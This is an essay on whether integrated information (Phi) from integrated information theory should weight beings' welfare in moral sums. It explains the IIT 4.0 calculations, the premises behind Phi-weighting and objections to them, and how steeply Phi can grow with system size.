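# Integrated information (Phi) as a moral weight when welfare is summed

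## What Phi is and what a moral weight is

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. It is unusual in assigning every conscious system a definite quantity of consciousness, written Φ (the Greek capital phi), which anyone with a complete description of the system's causal workings could in principle calculate.

Many people think a good decision is, at least in part, one that makes things better overall for everyone it affects. If those affected include animals, and perhaps one day machines, we have to decide whether a benefit of a given size counts the same whoever receives it. A being's moral weight is a number for how much such a benefit counts when that being receives it. Φ looks like a candidate because, if beings differ in how much consciousness they have, perhaps their welfare should count for more or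 less accordingly. Whether Φ should be used this way depends a good deal on what it measures.

### Five properties of experience

Tononi starts from experience and works towards the brain, while most theorists do the reverse. His first claim is that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having an experience of doubting. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which sets out the current version of the theory, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) add five properties that they think every conceivable experience has. They call these properties axioms and pair each with a postulate, a property that a physical system must have to support experience.

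- Intrinsicality: an experience exists for the one who has it, so the system must have causes and effects within itself.
- Information: an experience is this particular one, so the system's present state must single out a particular cause state and a particular effect state.
- Integration: an experience is one whole, so the system must single out those states as a whole, in a way that separate parts could not.
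- Exclusion: an experience has definite borders, so the system must consist of a definite set of units, the most irreducible among all the sets that overlap.
- Composition: an experience has structure (a book, a blue colour, the blue being on the book), so subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, which can overlap.

The postulates do not follow logically from the axioms. Albantakis and colleagues describe the step between them as an "inference to a good explanation", which can be challenged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the example of epiphenomenalists, who agree that conscious states exist and have causes but deny that they cause anything further, and so would not grant that existence requires causal power. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, consider exclusion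 a reasonable assumption, but the only axiom that introspection does not make obvious.

Tononi concludes that an experience is identical to a certain structure of causes and effects within a physical system. If the theory is right, Φ measures consciousness itself, whereas a brain scan shows at best a symptom of it. This is why Φ interests people who want a moral weight.

### From transition probabilities to a subject

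The calculation begins with units. A unit is anything with two or more states that an experimenter can observe and set, such as a neuron or a logic gate. Imagine putting the system into each of its possible states in turn and recording how likely each state is to come next. A system of n on/off units has 2ⁿ states, so for three units the record is a table with eight rows and eight columns. This table, the transition probability matrix, is the only input. (Someone must also fix how large the units are and how long a time step lasts, which IIT calls the grain.)

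Next comes a candidate set of units, with everything outside it treated as background. How strongly does its present state s point to some particular next state s′? IIT's measure is

intrinsic effect information = p(s′ | s) × log₂[ p(s′ | s) / p(s′) ]

where p(s′ | s) is the probability that s leads to s′, and p(s′) is the probability of s′ averaged over all possible present states, which amounts to chance. The logarithm measures how far the present state lifts s′ above chance. The factor in front lowers the value when the system might go to several different states. The result comes in "ibits", or intrinsic bits.

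That factor has a large effect. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of four units whose present state completely determines their next state, for a value of 4 ibits. If one unit is made noisy, so that it enters the correct next state with probability 0.6, the value falls by more than half, to 1.95 ibits. A parallel formula covers the likely cause of the present state. The system's cause state and effect state are those with the highest values.

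To test for integration, one cuts the set into parts and replaces the signals that cross the cut with random noise, in one direction or both. The probability of the singled-out state usually drops, and the same formula measures this loss, using the probability after the cut in place of chance. One takes the smaller of the cause-side and effect-side losses, then repeats this for every possible cut. The minimum partition, which Marshall and colleagues call the system's "weakest link", is the cut with the smallest loss in proportion to the largest loss that such a cut could produce. The loss across this cut is φs, the system integrated information. If some cut makes no difference, φs is zero and the set is not one system. A purely feed-forward network, where signals travel only one way, always has φs = 0, however sophisticated its behaviour.

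Many overlapping sets can have positive φs, but the exclusion postulate allows only one of them to be conscious. The set with the highest φs is a complex, and every set that overlaps with it is excluded. The search then repeats among the remaining units. In a three-unit example from Albantakis and colleagues, a pair of units has a φs of 0.17, the whole trio 0.13, and one member of the pair on its own 0.04, so the pair is the complex. According to IIT, there is a subject there, and the third unit is not part of it, even though it exchanges signals with the pair.

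### From a subject to its quantity of consciousness

φs determines which units make up a subject, but it does not measure how much consciousness that subject has. To find that quantity, one has to look at the structure inside the complex.

Any subset of the units, from a single unit up to the whole complex, contributes a *distinction* if it meets two conditions. Its current state must have a cause and an effect within the complex that no cut through the subset would preserve, and that cause and effect must fit the states that the whole complex singles out. Each distinction has its own value, φd, which is again the smaller of a cause-side and an effect-side figure. A complex of n units has at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions.

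The causes and effects of different distinctions often fall on the same units in the same states. Each such overlap is a *relation*, and it too gets a value, φr, which depends on how many units the distinctions share and on the weakest distinction in the group. Then

Φ = (sum of all φd) + (sum of all φr).

At this stage, Φ is calculated by summing over a structure, without cutting the complex as a whole. A system can therefore be hard to split and still have a low Φ.

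One example in Albantakis and colleagues is simple enough to check by hand. Six on/off units form a ring, and each copies the unit before it with about 98 per cent reliability. One unit is on and the other five are off.

The first quantity to calculate is φs. The present state predicts the next one (the same pattern, moved one place along) with probability 0.98⁶, or about 0.90. The minimum partition divides the ring into two arcs and cuts the two links between them. Each cut lowers the probability of a correct prediction across that link from 0.98 to 0.5, a loss of log₂(0.98/0.5), or about 0.97. φs is therefore roughly 0.90 × 2 × 0.97, or 1.75 ibits; the published figure is 1.74. No smaller group of units in the ring forms a loop, so none is integrated, and the whole ring is the complex.

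Φ is the sum of the values of the ring's distinctions and relations. Each unit has one cause, the unit behind it, and one effect, the unit in front. That makes six distinctions of about 0.956 ibits each, or 5.74 together. Pairs and larger groups add nothing, because each unit has only one input and a group does only what its members do separately. Each unit is also the effect of the unit behind it and the cause of the unit in front, and these two roles form a relation if they require the same state, on or off. With one unit on and five off, that happens at four of the six units. Each relation is worth half a distinction, about 0.478, because each distinction covers two units and only one of them overlaps. The four relations add 1.91, so the total is 5.74 + 1.91 = 7.65 ibits, the value Albantakis and colleagues publish.

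The next example has six units in the same on/off pattern, wired as a "specialized lattice" in which the units have different functions and partly overlapping inputs and outputs. The lattice has 27 of 63 possible distinctions and more than 1.5 million relations. Its Φ is 11,452, about 1,500 times that of the six-unit ring.

Three small circuits illustrate the difference between φs and Φ. Each has three units, counts eight coins and then opens a gate, so nobody could tell them apart from the outside. Two of the circuits have the same φs, 2 ibits, but one has a Φ of 21.01 and the other 3.64. The third has only one-way connections from one unit to the other two, so its φs is zero and it splits into three tiny complexes. Using φs as a moral weight would count the two integrated circuits equally, while using Φ would give one nearly six times the weight of the other. Albantakis and colleagues state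 explicitly that Φ corresponds to the quantity of consciousness, so a weight for "how much consciousness" has to use Φ, which observers cannot infer from behaviour.

Φ belongs to a system in a particular state, and it changes when the state does. In a five-unit network from the same paper, Φ is 22.26 while all the units work and one particular unit is on. It falls somewhat if that unit switches off, and to 3.35 if the experimenter disables the unit so that it is stuck at off. A working unit that is off still contributes to the structure because it could have been on. If Φ is used as a moral weight, a being's weight may therefore change from one moment to the next.

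Earlier versions of the theory, such as the one the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, used a single phi both to find the conscious system and to measure how conscious it was. Version 4.0 introduced a new measure of information and an explicit count of relations, so its figures are not on the same scale as those in older papers.

Nobody can compute the exact Φ of a brain. Barrett and colleagues, who defend IIT against several common criticisms, also object to reading a high Φ as "more consciousness". They would describe a conscious state by its average Φ over a period, how much its contents vary, and how complex its structure is. They also think it is unclear which aspect of experience Φ captures by itself. If they are right, a moral weight based on Φ alone covers only one of several dimensions, and its defenders need to explain why they chose that one.

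### Status, weight and welfare

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas smashing a window may wrong its owner but not the window. In this sense, a being either has moral status or doesn't, and a person can accept that dogs have it without having a view on how a dog's interests compare with a child's.

A being's moral weight is the factor by which one multiplies its welfare before adding it to everyone else's. Gains and losses count in full for a being with weight 1 and by half for a being with weight 0.5.

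Welfare is how well or badly things are going for the being itself. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in (pleasant experience, getting what one wants, a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge), but on most views pleasure and pain are at least a large part of it. The pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience is called its valence. A toothache has negative valence, and a warm bath usually has positive valence. Φ is never negative, so it cannot be used alone to distinguish a toothache from a bath. The axioms don't include valence either. Albantakis and colleagues considered affect as a candidate but left it out because, they argue, one can conceive of an experience with no mood.

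A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst its welfare can be at a given moment. If one animal's welfare can run from −10 to +10 and another's from −100 to +100, their ranges are 20 and 200. When both are at their worst, the second animal is ten times worse off. A plain sum already includes this difference, because it adds −100 for the second animal and only −10 for the first.

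A wide welfare range is easy to confuse with a high moral weight. The view that richer consciousness makes pains worse is a claim about welfare ranges, so it belongs in the welfare figures. Giving high-Φ beings a higher moral weight means counting their pains for more than equally bad pains in other beings. A person could hold either view, or neither. But if the only evidence for a high weight is that the being's pains are worse, and the welfare figures already include this, multiplying by Φ counts the same fact twice.

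### Two ways to add up

Let uᵢ stand for the welfare of being i, on a scale common to all the beings involved. (Finding such a scale is hard even between two humans, and here it is simply assumed.) The unweighted total is

W = Σ uᵢ

and the weighted total is

W = Σ f(Φᵢ)·uᵢ

where Φᵢ is the being's Φ and f is a weighting function, a rule that turns a value of Φ into a moral weight. If f gives 1 to every being, the weighted total is just the unweighted one again. If f gives 1 to any being with a Φ above zero and 0 to everything else, then Φ decides who has moral status and plays no further part. The simplest rule that does more is f(Φ) = Φ, where weight is proportional to Φ. Multiplying every weight by the same constant never changes which option comes out ahead, so it makes no difference whether a typical human gets a weight of 1 or of a million. Only the ratios between beings matter.

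Here are three invented beings and two policies, P and Q. The figures are made up to show the arithmetic and do not represent any real species or machine.

| | Φ | Welfare under P | Welfare under Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being X | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Being Y | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Being Z | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Unweighted total | | 11 | 7 |
| Weighted total, f(Φ) = Φ | | 34 | 64 |

Without weights, P is better by 11 to 7. With weights proportional to Φ, P scores 10×2 + 2×5 + 1×4 = 34 and Q scores 10×6 + 2×3 + 1×(−2) = 64. The ranking reverses, although nobody's welfare has changed. Z's welfare is negative under Q, but its suffering lowers the weighted total by only 2 points, to 64.

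If Y and Z each have a weight of 1, Q ranks above P whenever X's weight is more than 2, so the reversal doesn't require a tenfold difference.

The reversal also depends on the choice of f. If f(Φ) = 1 + log₁₀ Φ instead, each tenfold increase in Φ adds only one to the weight. X then has a weight of 2, Y about 1.3 and Z 1. Policy P scores about 14.5 and Q about 13.9, so P is ahead again. Both rules give more weight to beings with more Φ, but they produce opposite rankings of the two policies. Someone convinced that Φ matters morally therefore still has to choose f, because calculating Φ doesn't determine it.

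The theory also produces much larger gaps for real examples than the tenfold gap between X and Z. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the ring and the lattice of six units each had some welfare. Under f(Φ) = Φ, one unit of welfare for the lattice would outweigh a thousand for the ring.

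## The argument for weighting welfare by Phi

Hardly anyone has argued in print for multiplying welfare by Φ. Several supporters of IIT think some creatures are more conscious than others, and a few connect this with ethics, but they don't offer a formula. Anyone making the case for a Φ weight has to assemble it from their remarks and add moral premises they mostly leave unstated.

### Who has suggested it

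Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who has worked on IIT with Tononi, comes close to proposing Phi as a moral weight. When a podcast interview, Sentientism's *Christof Koch and IIT*, turned to trade-offs between different kinds of sentient being, he said that humans are "vastly more conscious" than dogs or fish, and that IIT offers a "natural scale" because one can in principle measure how much consciousness an individual has. He also thinks that morality ultimately has to minimise the suffering of all creatures that can experience anything. But he doesn't go on to propose a moral weight. He doesn't say how many fish would matter as much as one human, or whether the scale could be used to answer that question.

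Koch's own choices depend on whether a being is conscious, not on how conscious it is. He gave up meat on the night his dog died because he could not reconcile his grief for her with eating lambs and pigs. He also denies that present-day computers have moral rights, because he thinks they have no experiences at all.

In the coda to his book *The Feeling of Life Itself* (2019), Koch urges readers to stop treating humans as the centre of the ethical universe and recommends vegetarianism. In his review of the book, *Conscious Matter and Matters of Conscience*, the philosopher Matthew Owen calls Koch's position a "moral ladder based on consciousness". Such a ladder ranks creatures but doesn't specify how much more one should count than another.

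Tononi seems to come closest to this argument in *Consciousness* (2015), a paper with Koch. They call it urgent to find out which systems are conscious, because of brain-damaged patients, other species and increasingly capable machines. They are concerned with whether these systems have experiences, and of what kind, which is a different question from how much their interests should count.

The writer Arturo Macías is more explicit about moral weights. He regards IIT as the best available theory of consciousness and thinks a being's moral weight depends on the intensity of its conscious experience. He objects to estimates in which ten animals with 100-gram brains count roughly the same as one animal with a 1-kilogram brain. In his view, the intensity of consciousness grows much faster than the number of nodes and connections in a network. If, purely as an illustration, it grew with the square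 of brain mass, the larger animal would match a hundred of the smaller ones instead of ten.

Macías allows an exception for physical pain. He suggests that pain and pleasure are simple functions, so large vertebrates may feel physical pain about as intensely as humans do. This is a big exception, since physical pain is much of what is at stake in decisions about animals. His claim about growth concerns how consciousness depends on brain size, but he doesn't give a rule for how moral importance depends on consciousness.

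Even Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which asks which beings have moral status, leaves moral weight aside.

### Four roles for Φ

Φ could set the threshold for moral status, so that any being with a Φ above zero matters for its own sake. This fits what Roelofs and Kuske (2024), in *If Panpsychism Is True, Then What?*, call broad sentientism, the view that every being capable of any kind of experience has moral status, and nothing else does. One attraction of this threshold is that it is sharp. According to a summary of *Ethics without sentience*, François Kammerer argues that moral status must be determinate, whereas on many views of consciousness it is indeterminate whether some creatures are sentient. IIT may avoid this problem because a system's Φ is either zero or above zero.

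If every conscious being counts morally, a great many things count. Koch, in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, thinks that even a bacterium probably has a "tiny glow of experience". Narrow sentientism would exclude any being that cannot feel good or bad. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics defends a restriction of this kind, arguing that people treat "able to have experiences" as if it meant "able to feel pleasure and pain" because the word "sentient" covers both.

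Much of the ethical discussion of IIT is about this threshold. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), for example, describes two opposite mistakes: enslaving conscious machines, and spending limited resources on caring for machines that feel nothing. Counting more things as conscious may not change much in practice. Gottlieb and Fischer conclude this about panpsychism, the view that the fundamental constituents of matter are conscious, in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism* (2024).

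Φ could also be used to rank beings. If rescuers could save only one of two animals from a fire, they would save the one with the higher Φ, other things being equal. But a ranking doesn't help when the choice is between different numbers of animals. It puts a dog above a bee but doesn't settle whether to save one dog over two bees, or over two million.

A multiplier, the f(Φᵢ) in the weighted total, does settle that. Only this one of the four roles makes Φ a moral weight in the strict sense.

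Finally, consciousness might be valuable in itself, so that a world is better for containing more Φ, whatever its inhabitants feel. Some of Koch's language could encourage this view. In Nautilus' *What Counts as Consciousness*, he describes consciousness as the only thing that exists for itself and everything else as derivative. But a person could accept this claim about existence without thinking that more existence is better.

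Multiplying welfare by Φ can have the opposite effect from counting Φ as valuable in itself. Suppose a being has a Φ of 10 and a welfare of −2. If the multiplier is f(Φ) = Φ, the being contributes −20 to the total, so its high Φ makes its suffering a stronger reason to help. If instead each unit of Φ adds one unit of value, the being contributes −2 + 10 = +8, and the world is better for containing it even though it suffers.

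### The premises

The argument for the multiplier has four premises.

1. A being's welfare matters only as the being experiences it.
2. The more conscious a being is, the more the same good or harm matters.
3. Φ measures how conscious a being is.
4. Ratios of Φ are ratios of moral importance.

If all four are true, a being with ten times the Φ should have ten times the moral weight, which is the rule f(Φ) = Φ.

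Only premise 3 comes from IIT. Owen objects that Koch speaks of animal rights and moral duties as if they followed from the theory, when it implies only that animals, and perhaps other forms of life, are conscious. Owen thinks a Judeo-Christian worldview can justify the moral claims. One can reject that suggestion and still accept his point that the moral premises need their own defence.

The best support for premise 1 is that it is hard to see who would benefit from anything if there were no experience. This is much of the appeal of sentientism. The main objection is that some things seem bad for people who never feel their effects. Suppose two women have lives that feel exactly the same throughout, but one of them has friends who secretly despise her. Many people would say that her life is going worse. Roelofs and Kuske add the case of a conscious being that never feels anything pleasant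 or unpleasant but has desires and goals, so others could harm it by frustrating them. Someone persuaded by these examples could still use Φ to weight the part of welfare that consists of experience, but would need another account of the rest.

Premise 1 also does not establish that degree matters, so the argument needs Premise 2 to establish it. A being has to be alive to be in pain, but nobody thinks that its pain counts for more if it is more alive.

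### Whether more consciousness makes a harm matter more

A surgeon's cut would be terrible for a patient who is wide awake, and she wouldn't feel it at all if she were fully unconscious. As an anaesthetist slowly puts her under, it would be strange for the importance of the cut to stay constant until she loses all consciousness and then drop to nothing. Presumably it falls as her consciousness fades.

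IIT's supporters have a further reason to want premise 2. If bacteria have a tiny amount of experience, and if any of it is good or bad for them, then under equal weights their interests might outweigh everyone else's because there are so many of them. Giving less weight to beings with lower Φ still counts bacteria's interests but limits their influence on the total.

I don't think either point is decisive, though, and the anaesthetic shows why.

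As the patient loses consciousness, the cut hurts less, so she loses less welfare, and an unweighted sum already reflects this. Testing premise 2 requires holding the harm fixed. Suppose a drowsy man and an alert man have toothaches that are equally bad for them. It is hard to find a reason to treat the alert man first. If his experience is larger and has more pain in it (Philip Trammell's "experience size"), then his toothache is worse, and the difference belongs in the welfare figures. Bacteria, likewise, may have welfare ranges so small that even vast numbers of them add little to an unweighted total.

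Premise 2 is also hard to confine to comparisons between species. Koch thinks that consciousness becomes richer between the womb and adulthood, increases as people get to know romance, games, novels and art, and disintegrates as the brain wears out. If Φ follows the same course, a given pain counts for less in a baby, or in someone with dementia, than in a well-read adult. Very few people would accept that. A defender could give every human the same weight, perhaps based on an average for the species, but would then have to explain why the average matters more than the Φ of the person in pain.

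### What "amount of consciousness" means

Premise 3 is a central claim of IIT. In *The Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (Philosophy Now), the philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch explains that the part of the human brain that supports consciousness has very high Φ and is therefore highly conscious, while systems with low Φ have only a small amount of consciousness.

Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) often cite the cerebellum, which contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Tononi and Koch report that patients who lose nearly all of it walk unsteadily and slur their speech, but don't complain of any loss of consciousness. According to IIT, the cerebellum has little integration despite its size because its signals travel largely one way. This is some evidence that integration matters for whether a system is conscious, but much weaker evidence that Φ measures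 how conscious the system is.

The main objection is that "how conscious" has no clear meaning. Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, lists five things that come in degrees:

- Intensity: a rock concert is more intense than a barely audible noise.
- Complexity: the sight of a Paris street has more in it than a smell of mint.
- Determinacy: a tomato looks sharper straight ahead than at the edge of vision.
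- Access: a being can take up more or less of its experience for use in thought and action.
- Repertoire: a being may be capable of many different experiences or only a few.

Pautz then asks which of these Φ could measure. Tononi has written that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious, which seems to rule out intensity and complexity. Determinacy and access have upper limits, since nobody can take in more than the whole of an experience, but Φ does not. That leaves repertoire. But suppose a woman looking at a white screen loses her sense of smell without noticing. Fewer experiences are now open to her, so her "level of consciousness" has fallen, even though everything feels exactly as before.

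Pautz complains that until supporters of IIT explain what they mean, they might as well claim that Φ measures "bling-value". He doesn't conclude that IIT is false.

The ambiguity matters a great deal if Φ is used as a moral weight. It makes sense to care more about a more intense pain, but it is much less obvious why a toothache should count for less in someone who has lost her sense of smell. Φ also does not seem to track intensity. Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that one tone can sound twice as loud as another without any doubling of Φ.

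Pautz was writing before version 4.0, which defines Φ as a sum over distinctions and relations. "Amount" now most naturally means the amount of structure in an experience. This meaning is clearer, but a defender of the argument has to accept that a toothache matters more when it is part of a more elaborate experience, even if most of the extra structure has nothing to do with the tooth.

In *Degrees of Consciousness*, Andrew Y. Lee defends the idea of degrees of consciousness against philosophers who think it is confused. His example is the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus. He argues that the best-known objections fail. He thinks that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, and that many theories imply that it does. Lee and Mankowitz, in *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’*, also argue that it makes sense to ask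 whether some creatures are more conscious than others.

So premise 3 is at least meaningful. But a distinction Lee draws in *The Light & the Room* suggests that premises 2 and 3 are hard to combine. When people describe consciousness as having the lights on inside, they may mean the light, which is whatever makes a being feel some way at all, or the lit room, which is what being that creature feels like. Φ in version 4.0 resembles an inventory of the room. Premise 2 is more attractive if "more consciousness" means a brighter light on the same toothache than if it means a fuller room, which may only contain more things besides the toothache.

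### From an ordering to ratios

Suppose the first three premises are true, so that beings with more Φ should have more weight. How much more?

Pautz argues that IIT commits its supporters to a ratio scale of consciousness, one with a true zero on which "twice as much" makes sense. They hold that Φ measures consciousness, and Φ has such a scale. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also assumed such a scale when he objected that, according to IIT, a simple device could be billions of times more conscious than a person. Tononi didn't dispute this in his reply.

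Weighting welfare in proportion to Phi then seems natural. Two equally conscious beings with the same pain count for twice as much as one. If consciousness is what makes their pain matter, it seems that the same amount of consciousness should count equally whether it is in two beings or in one.

A quantity can have a ratio scale without its importance being proportional to it. Money has a true zero, yet a person with ten times as much money is rarely ten times as well off. People's initial judgements about consciousness also usually support only an ordering, such as that a human is more conscious than a dog, and a dog more conscious than a bee. Every increasing function of Φ preserves that order, so these judgements can't show which of those functions to use as the weight.

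The choice of rule can decide which policy is best. In this invented example, each policy spares some beings one unit of suffering per being, and the last three columns give the weighted benefit under three rules.

| Policy | Beings spared | Φ of each | f(Φ) = Φ | f(Φ) = √Φ | f(Φ) = 1 + log₁₀ Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 300 | 90 |
| C | 200 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

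All three rules rank beings in the same order of consciousness, but the best policy is A under proportional weights, B under square-root weights and C under logarithmic weights. One being with a Φ of 10,000 counts for as much as 10,000 beings with a Φ of 1 under proportional weights, 100 under square-root weights and 5 under logarithmic weights.

Another problem with the logarithm is that its results depend on the unit used to measure Φ. Using a unit a hundredth the size of an ibit would make every value of Φ a hundred times larger. Ratios between weights would stay the same under the proportional and square-root rules, but the logarithmic weights of 5, 3 and 1 would become 7, 5 and 3. Sparing one being of the highest kind would then count for less than sparing three of the lowest (7 against 9), whereas it counts for more when Φ is measured in ibits (5 against 3). Among continuous increasing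 rules, only powers of Φ, such as Φ, √Φ or Φ², keep the ratios between weights the same in every unit.

If the rule is f(Φ) = Φᵃ, a single judgement about a trade-off is enough to fix the exponent a. For example, if sparing one being with a Φ of 10,000 matters as much as sparing ten with a Φ of 100, then a is ½, and the same being must also count for as much as a hundred with a Φ of 1. Φ lets us extend one comparison to all the others. But the first comparison has to come from somewhere other than Φ, and a moral weight was supposed to help us make such comparisons, such as how many dogs count for as much as one human.

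## How fast Phi grows with the size of a system

In the invented examples so far, one being's Φ was at most 10,000 times another's. If IIT is right, real gaps could be far larger, because the highest possible Φ rises very steeply with the number of units in a system. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) calculate how steeply it rises for systems of N on/off units in *Upper bounds for integrated information*. Some of their exponents contain exponents, so a caret marks a power here (2^3 is 8).

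### What one connection can contribute

The proof starts with a single connection. Suppose unit A is on, and this makes unit B come on at the next step with probability p. Cutting the connection means replacing A's signal with noise, so that B responds half the time as if A were on and half the time as if A were off. B still comes on with probability p in the first case, so even if it never comes on in the second, its overall probability is p/2. The loss is measured as a base-2 logarithm, so halving a probability gives a loss of exactly 1. The loss from cutting one connection is therefore at most 1 ibit.

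Given the present state, the units respond independently, so their probabilities multiply and the losses add. The total loss from cutting k connections is therefore at most k ibits.

Marshall and colleagues had already proved the matching result for cuts through a whole system. A system of N units has N(N − 1) one-way connections between different units, so its φs is at most N(N − 1). This upper bound is 30 for the six-unit ring described earlier, but the ring's φs is 1.74 because its minimum partition cuts only two links.

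The same reasoning limits the integrated information of each distinction. If a group of m units has its effect on e units, there are m × e possible connections between them (including any from a unit to itself), and the group's integrated information cannot be higher than that number.

### From connections to relations

A system of N units has at most 2^N − 1 distinctions, one for each possible group of units. To find a ceiling for their total, suppose that every group reaches its limit over all N units. The average group has N/2 units, which gives

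sum of all φd ≤ (N/2) × N × 2^N = (N²/2) × 2^N.

For ten units this is 51,200 ibits. Ten on/off units can store at most 10 bits in the ordinary information-theory sense, so integrated information is very different from storage capacity.

The number of relations grows much faster, because any set of overlapping distinctions forms one, as does a single distinction whose own cause and effect overlap. If all 2^N − 1 distinctions exist and all of them overlap, every non-empty set of them is a relation, giving 2^(2^N − 1) − 1 relations. A relation's value is at most that of the weakest distinction in it, which is at most N². The sum of all φr therefore has an upper bound that grows in proportion to N² × 2^(2^N).

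| Units | Highest φs | Most distinctions | Most relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 127 |
| 4 | 12 | 15 | 32,767 |
| 5 | 20 | 31 | 2,147,483,647 |
| 10 | 90 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10^307 |

Adding one unit to a system roughly doubles the number of possible distinctions. Each extra distinction doubles the number of possible relations, so adding one unit more than squares the number of possible relations. For 20 units, that number has over 315,000 digits. For 300 units, about as many as the roundworm *C. elegans* has neurons, that number has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

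### Minds one unit apart

The toy calculation below illustrates what this would mean for a moral weight. It uses the number of relations in place of Φ, and assumes that every mind has as many relations as its size allows and that weight is proportional to that number.

One five-unit mind then outweighs about 65,500 four-unit minds (2,147,483,647 divided by 32,767). One ten-unit mind outweighs about 2^512 nine-unit minds, a number with 155 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

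With ratios this large, it hardly matters how many smaller minds there are or how badly they suffer. Suppose one policy lowers the ten-unit mind's welfare by 10^-100 units, and another lowers the welfare of each of 10^50 nine-unit minds by one unit. The second policy has the higher weighted total. The total is still a sum, but in practice the effects on the largest minds determine how policies rank, and the welfare of other minds matters only when those effects are equal.

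Using a smaller power of Φ doesn't solve the problem. If a five-unit mind should count twice as much as a four-unit mind, the exponent in the toy calculation must be 1/16. But then a ten-unit mind counts as much as about 4.3 billion nine-unit minds, and an eleven-unit mind as much as about 2^64 ten-unit minds. No single exponent keeps the ratios moderate at every size, although a logarithm would shrink them much further.

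The extreme ratios come almost entirely from relations. Going from nine units to ten raises the ceiling on φs by a quarter, from 72 to 90, and multiplies the ceiling on the summed φd by about 2.5, but it multiplies the number of possible relations by 2^512. Version 4.0 introduced the explicit count of relations, so a person could accept much of IIT and still doubt that relations belong in a moral weight. Even without relations, extreme ratios would appear with larger differences in size, because a hundred extra units would multiply the ceiling on the summed φd by more than 10^30.

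Steep growth would stop bacteria from dominating the total, but it would also make the influence of nearly all other minds negligible, including most human ones. Any two people's brains very likely differ in their number of neurons, so if Φ followed the ceiling, the person with the largest complex could outweigh the rest of humanity. I think this is a serious objection to proportional weights if real brains come anywhere near that pattern.

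### Why systems fall short of the ceiling

The toy calculation assumes that every possible distinction exists and that all of them overlap. The ceiling on Φ also assumes that every distinction has its highest possible value, which Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove is impossible in any system with more than one unit.

A group's integrated information measures what the group does beyond what its parts do, so if the parts already do as much as they can, the group has nothing left to add. If ten units each copy their own state from one step to the next, each unit reaches its maximum of 1 ibit, but every larger group gets zero, so there are ten distinctions instead of 1,023. More generally, if a group reaches its limit over some set of units, no smaller group inside it or larger group containing it can reach its own limit over an overlapping set.

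Groups of the same size also limit each other's values when they share units. In the cases Zaeemzadeh and Tononi calculated, the maximum value for a group of a given size fell as the system grew, because the group overlapped with more others.

These results imply lower values for individual distinctions but only slightly slower growth in Φ, which depends mainly on how many distinctions overlap. Missing distinctions matter far more, because a ten-unit mind in the toy calculation loses 99.9 per cent of its relations if it has 1,013 distinctions instead of 1,023.

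A six-unit system with every possible distinction could have about 9 × 10^18 relations. The six-unit lattice from Albantakis and colleagues has only 27 distinctions, which lowers the maximum to 134 million relations, a reduction by a factor of about 69 billion. Only about 1.5 million of those relations exist because the distinctions don't all overlap, which reduces the number by a further factor of less than 90.

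Several features of real systems are likely to keep Φ low.

- **Noise.** A group can reach its limit only if it fixes the outcome with certainty, which noisy units prevent.
- **Redundancy.** In a variant of their four-unit example, Marshall and colleagues gave one unit the same input-output rule as another. Two different past states could then have led to the present one, and the information about the cause fell from 4 ibits to 1.5. The information about the effect fell to 3.
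- **Fault lines.** A system with weak links between its parts may break up into several complexes. If a ten-unit complex splits into two five-unit ones (a miniature version of the split-brain case), the most relations they can have between them is about 4.3 billion, instead of 9 × 10^307.
- **Irregular wiring.** Because the weakest distinction in a relation limits its value, extra strength in the others is partly wasted. The total is highest when distinctions that cover the same number of units have equal values. A regular grid can come close to this, but random wiring cannot.

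A system's wiring can matter as much as its size. If the cause and effect of each distinction cover only the units that make up that distinction, each unit lies within about half of the distinctions. The ceiling on the summed φr then grows with 2^(2^(N − 1)) instead of 2^(2^N). For ten units, this lowers the ceiling by a factor of roughly 2^512, about as much as removing one unit does in the toy calculation.

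Φ changes with a system's state, so a design that is best in one state may not be best in another. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi leave open how a system could have high values in several states. A mind that lost ten distinctions as its state changed could lose nearly all its moral weight, even if its pain felt just as bad.

### Which designs came close

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi built small systems and calculated their totals with PyPhi, a software package for IIT, to test whether the steep growth is only an artefact of a loose upper bound.

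In their own design, a unit that is off stays off if at least K − 1 other units are off too, where K is a chosen group size. In every other case, the unit is on at the next step. When the whole system is off, each group of K units is therefore enough to guarantee that its own members stay off. In larger systems, the best K is close to half the number of units, because mid-sized groups are the most numerous. It can be slightly more than half. With twelve units, there are 924 groups of six and 792 groups of seven, but the groups of seven contribute more in total because each can reach a higher value.

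They compared this design with three others:

- tables of transition probabilities filled at random with 0s and 1s;
- tables filled with random probabilities between 0 and 1;
- a seven-unit system based on the Hamming code, a method of correcting errors in data, which the physicist Max Tegmark had suggested as a good candidate for high integrated information.

For each kind of random table, they kept the best result from 100 runs.

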